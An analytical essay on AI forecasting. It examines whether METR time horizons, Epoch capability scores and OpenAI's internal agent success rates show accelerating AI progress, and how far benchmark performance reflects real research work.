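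METR had more evidence because it also saw scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no change in pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. On this reading, progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently become twice as fast. dprkay also warns that the error bars are so large that the whole pattern could be noise.

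*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers a different explanation. After METR's assessment came out, nostalgebraist pointed out there that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration at the time, then sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company's rate of progress therefore roughly doubled once, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. The later change might simply be due to Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

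This fits the smaller speed-up that METR found across all developers, and its view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. METR's judgement that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration counts against it, but the reasons for that judgement are redacted. The staff METR interviewed did not all agree, and one researcher preferred an explanation that the published text describes only as a redacted non-AI factor. The scores seem most likely to show a steeper slope with some jump at Mythos. It is still unclear how much of that slope comes from AI doing research.

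Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, but gw reads this as a one-time recovery of lost ground. It is therefore also unclear whether this faster rate will hold.

### Which observations would separate the views

Any slowdown should be visible in the time horizon fairly soon. The next table starts from a time horizon of 40 hours in early October 2026. The last row shows one example of faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

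| Growth from October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 | April 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower: doubling every 7 months | 72 hours | 131 hours | 238 hours |
| Steady: doubling every 3.6 months | 127 hours | 403 hours | 1,280 hours |
| Faster: 3.6 months, shrinking by 10% each time | 133 hours | 576 hours | 3,800 hours |

The choice of tasks alone can often change a measured horizon by a factor of two. In April 2027, the forecasts for slower and steady growth will still differ by less than that. By October 2027 they will differ by a factor of three, which METR should be able to detect if it has enough long tasks. Telling steady growth from faster growth will take until about April 2028. By then, the forecast horizons will be tasks that take a person most of a work year or longer, which may be too long for anyone to time.

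Acceleration may therefore show up earlier in the capabilities index. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176 for the next record model. If the public frontier's pace had doubled in June 2026, it would be at about 178 by then, just above the interval. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would be at about 174 and probably stay inside the interval for roughly another year. Between June and mid-August, when the data end, no public model beat Fable 5's score, while the trend line rose to 164.5. This is weak evidence against a doubling across the industry, though gaps of a few months between records are normal.

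Comparing companies would help identify the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If coding agents are speeding up research, OpenAI and Google should speed up again too, since they also have strong agents. If Anthropic was instead catching up on reinforcement learning, its progress should continue steadily at the new pace and the other companies should not speed up again. Several more models from each company, perhaps a year's worth, should be enough to tell. A second assessment inside Anthropic could identify the cause sooner, particularly if the company let METR publish more of the evidence.

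## Whether benchmark forecasts describe real work

A forecast can be right about a benchmark but wrong about what agents do in practice. On a benchmark, an agent gets all the files and instructions it needs, and a program checks whether it succeeded. An engineer at a company has to find out what colleagues want, work in code that other people are changing, and judge when the result is good enough.

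Most people on both sides agree that agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks, but they disagree about how large the gap is and whether it is growing. A constant gap would delay every forecast date by the same amount. For example, if agents' time horizons on real work are always a tenth as long as on benchmarks, the delay is about a year at the recent pace of growth. If the gap is widening, the forecast growth rate is also too high for real work.

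### The case against METR's tasks

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* starts from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program has to be able to score the result of each METR task, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and it rarely has to economise on a scarce resource. A single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

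METR divided these differences into 16 "messiness factors" and rated its longer tasks on them. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. That figure dates from early 2025, when the best agents had a horizon of about an hour, so it does not show how today's agents would do. The trend matters more for forecasting, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents had improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner tasks.

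Witkin also objects that METR paid the people it timed by the hour, which rewarded slow work, although it also offered bonuses for speed. METR usually responds that such errors affect the level of its estimates and not the trend. In its first paper, it argued that even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, agents would still be able to do many software tasks that take people days or weeks within a decade.

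Witkin replies that the errors vary by task. Specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's testers did but save little time on the short ones. The true range of task lengths would then be narrower, and horizons would double more slowly. But METR's recordings contain an error in the opposite direction. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Subtracting that time would shorten the short tasks most, widen the range and make growth look faster. Witkin's criticism therefore applies more strongly to the hours on METR's chart than to its slope.

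One reader of the essay asked critics to make concrete predictions about where the trend would fail. The reader noted that some people had expected the trend to hold only for software, and that METR's later study of other subjects had probably proved them wrong. But that study also used benchmarks, so it could not show how well agents do real work.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

Company records come closer to real work because employees choose the tasks for their own purposes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention. It groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows are rough calculations from an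 S-shaped curve drawn through the two success rates for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizons are fairly stable because they lie close to the measured task lengths, but the 80% horizons require a much longer extrapolation. Rounding in the published percentages could by itself put the October figure between 12 and 21 minutes.

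Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, which a single horizon for "AI research" doesn't show. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. In logits, that difference is more than twice the improvement on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October.

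OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the success rates don't measure changes in ability alone. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents complete 30% of clear tasks and 5% of vague ones in March, and 70% and 20% in October. If the share of vague tasks stays at 30%, overall success rises from about 23% to 55%. If researchers come to trust the agents and increase the share of vague tasks to 60%, overall success reaches only 40%, and the same change in ability looks about half as large.

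Completing a task unaided is also a strict standard, because an agent that needs one correction during a day's work can still save a lot of time. According to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours in an earlier OpenAI report from September needed human intervention.

Researchers hand over only part of their work to agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the September report, which divided research into six phases, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Agents did a growing share of the implementation and experiments but rarely did any high-level planning. The agents' success rate on a random sample of everything researchers do would probably be lower than the published figures.

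### Naam's comparison

In November, the writer Ramez Naam used the company data to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the best-known forecasts are badly wrong. Naam compared agents' 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that the agents' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would imply. The Google figures come from the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

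| Forecast or estimate | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon implied by the ECI score of the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Horizon implied by the best ECI score on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the rough calculation above. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says humans are still involved while some components become automated.

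Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to grade them, and that forecasters relied on benchmarks only because better data did not exist. Naam also claims that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is growing, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict.

### How much of the gap remains

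The forecasts in Naam's comparison are converted from capability scores, which makes the largest ratios doubtful. METR measured a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for the newest models in November. Its first paper found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, so 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours. The 26.7 hours inferred from the ECI is about three or four times as long. Replacing it with 7 to 10 hours reduces OpenAI's ratio from 133 to between 33 and 50.

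An addendum to Naam's essay considers three objections: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other companies, and some internal tasks may be impossible. Comparing each company's work with the estimate for its own model answers the second objection, because Anthropic's lead can't affect that comparison. The gap is still 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google.

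The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers may ask for an experiment that can't work, or leave out information the agent can't get. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length. The next table repeats the calculation from OpenAI's October figures, assuming the same share of tasks is impossible in both groups.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon on the remaining tasks |
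|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 1.3 hours |
| 50% | 4.5 hours |

Naam's figures imply a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model. Even if half the tasks were impossible, the internal horizon would still be shorter than the benchmark horizon. Impossible tasks can therefore explain part of the gap, but almost certainly not all of it.

Whose time the hours measure may explain more of the gap. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to people who know the company's systems, whereas METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. If the same difference applies at OpenAI, it reduces a 33-fold gap to somewhere between twofold and sevenfold. The gap still matters, because a manager who reads "40 hours" as a week of an experienced employee's work will greatly overestimate what the agent can do. But the difference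 between newcomers and maintainers existed before the recent growth in horizons, so it is more likely to delay the forecast dates than to change the growth rate.

Using an 80% success rate also makes the gap look larger. At 50%, METR's 40 hours is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data. Which success rate matters depends on the work. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful if someone can check its results in a minute, but one that watches an expensive training run overnight needs to be far more reliable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that for something like scientific breakthroughs, any success rate at all would be transformative.

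Success rates on individual tasks also don't measure how much agents add to the company's research as a whole. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but answers this large suggest that the researchers find the agents useful.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) reports that researchers' use of coding agents grew by about 900% after July and that lines of code per contributor also rose, but that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion that AI has helped make progress at Anthropic about twice as fast, since OpenAI's models are not far behind and should have had a similar effect.

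That inference is reasonable but not strong. Experiments need computing power, so their number may stop rising even while agents make each one better. As Naam complains, Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

### Tasks that need judgement

The best reason to expect the gap between benchmark performance and real work to widen is that reinforcement learning works better on tasks that a program can check. Companies can therefore improve agents at programming and mathematics faster than at choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

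Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

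The same update also reports progress in designing evaluations. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than real usefulness, since none of the designs was useful to METR. Still, the higher rating is some evidence that agents' judgement has improved as well as their coding.

How fast agents are improving is much harder to say. Forecasters can't calculate a doubling time from a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar, and different researchers might place the bar differently. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Forecasters can use these results to judge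 whether agents are ready to do research alone, but not yet to predict when they will be.

### Whether agents speed up experienced developers

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by measuring how long people take to do their normal work with and without AI. METR published its first study of this kind in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but tasks took them 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had reduced their working time by 20%.

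The result surprised many people because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers used, had a horizon of about an hour. But the developers were maintainers, and a one-hour horizon may correspond to only 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work. The tasks in the study took them about two hours on average, so METR's own measurements gave good reason to expect agents to fail at most of this work.

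In METR's February 2026 update, developers from the first study finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers in about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. They correspond to the uplift factors of 1.04 to 1.2 mentioned earlier, which are probably too low because some developers were unwilling to work without AI.

The large change for returning developers, from 19% more time to 18% less, suggests that real work does benefit as benchmark scores rise, but after a delay. Forecasters can't extrapolate a growth rate from this change, because there are only two measurements and developers selected their tasks differently each time. As agents become more useful, fewer people will agree to work without them, so experiments of this design will become harder to run.

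### Constant or widening

Defenders of the benchmark trend can cite the web browser and C compiler that agents wrote in early 2026, both far beyond the agents' measured time horizons. Benchmarks can evidently underestimate agents as well as overestimate them, at least on work with a precise specification and good tests. But neither project shows that an agent could do a month of a company's ordinary work.

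As a first estimate, OpenAI's figures suggest that the gap grew by about half in the seven months from March to October. The implied 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. At METR's pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have risen 3.9-fold. The internal horizon at 80% hardly changed, which agrees with Naam's claim, but that estimate is the least reliable in the data. A shift towards harder tasks would also make the internal horizon appear to grow more slowly than it really did.

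At these rates, agents would reach a 50% horizon of one work month (167 hours) on METR's tasks around mid-2027. On OpenAI's internal work, where the horizon starts at 2.2 hours, they would reach it in late summer 2028 if the gap stays constant, or in spring 2029 if the horizon keeps doubling every five months.

The most useful evidence would come from running every new model on the same sample of real tasks, so that the mix of tasks stays constant. A company could build this sample by saving several hundred past assignments, with the code and data as they stood at the time. People could then attempt some of the tasks that agents fail, to estimate how many are impossible. The company would also need to run the same models on METR's tasks, to measure their time horizons directly instead of inferring them from the ECI.

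Such a sample could be cheaper than a new benchmark with tasks of similar length, because employees have already written the tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Judgement tasks would still need human graders. They should score old and new models together without knowing which is which, because their standards may otherwise rise as the models improve.

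A year of such data should be enough for a first answer. If the gap stays constant and METR's pace continues, OpenAI's agents should complete about 71% of the company's four-to-eight-hour tasks by October 2027. If their horizon keeps doubling only every five months, they should complete about 62%. A nine-point difference is easy to detect with several hundred tasks run many times each, but a small change in what researchers choose to delegate could hide it completely.
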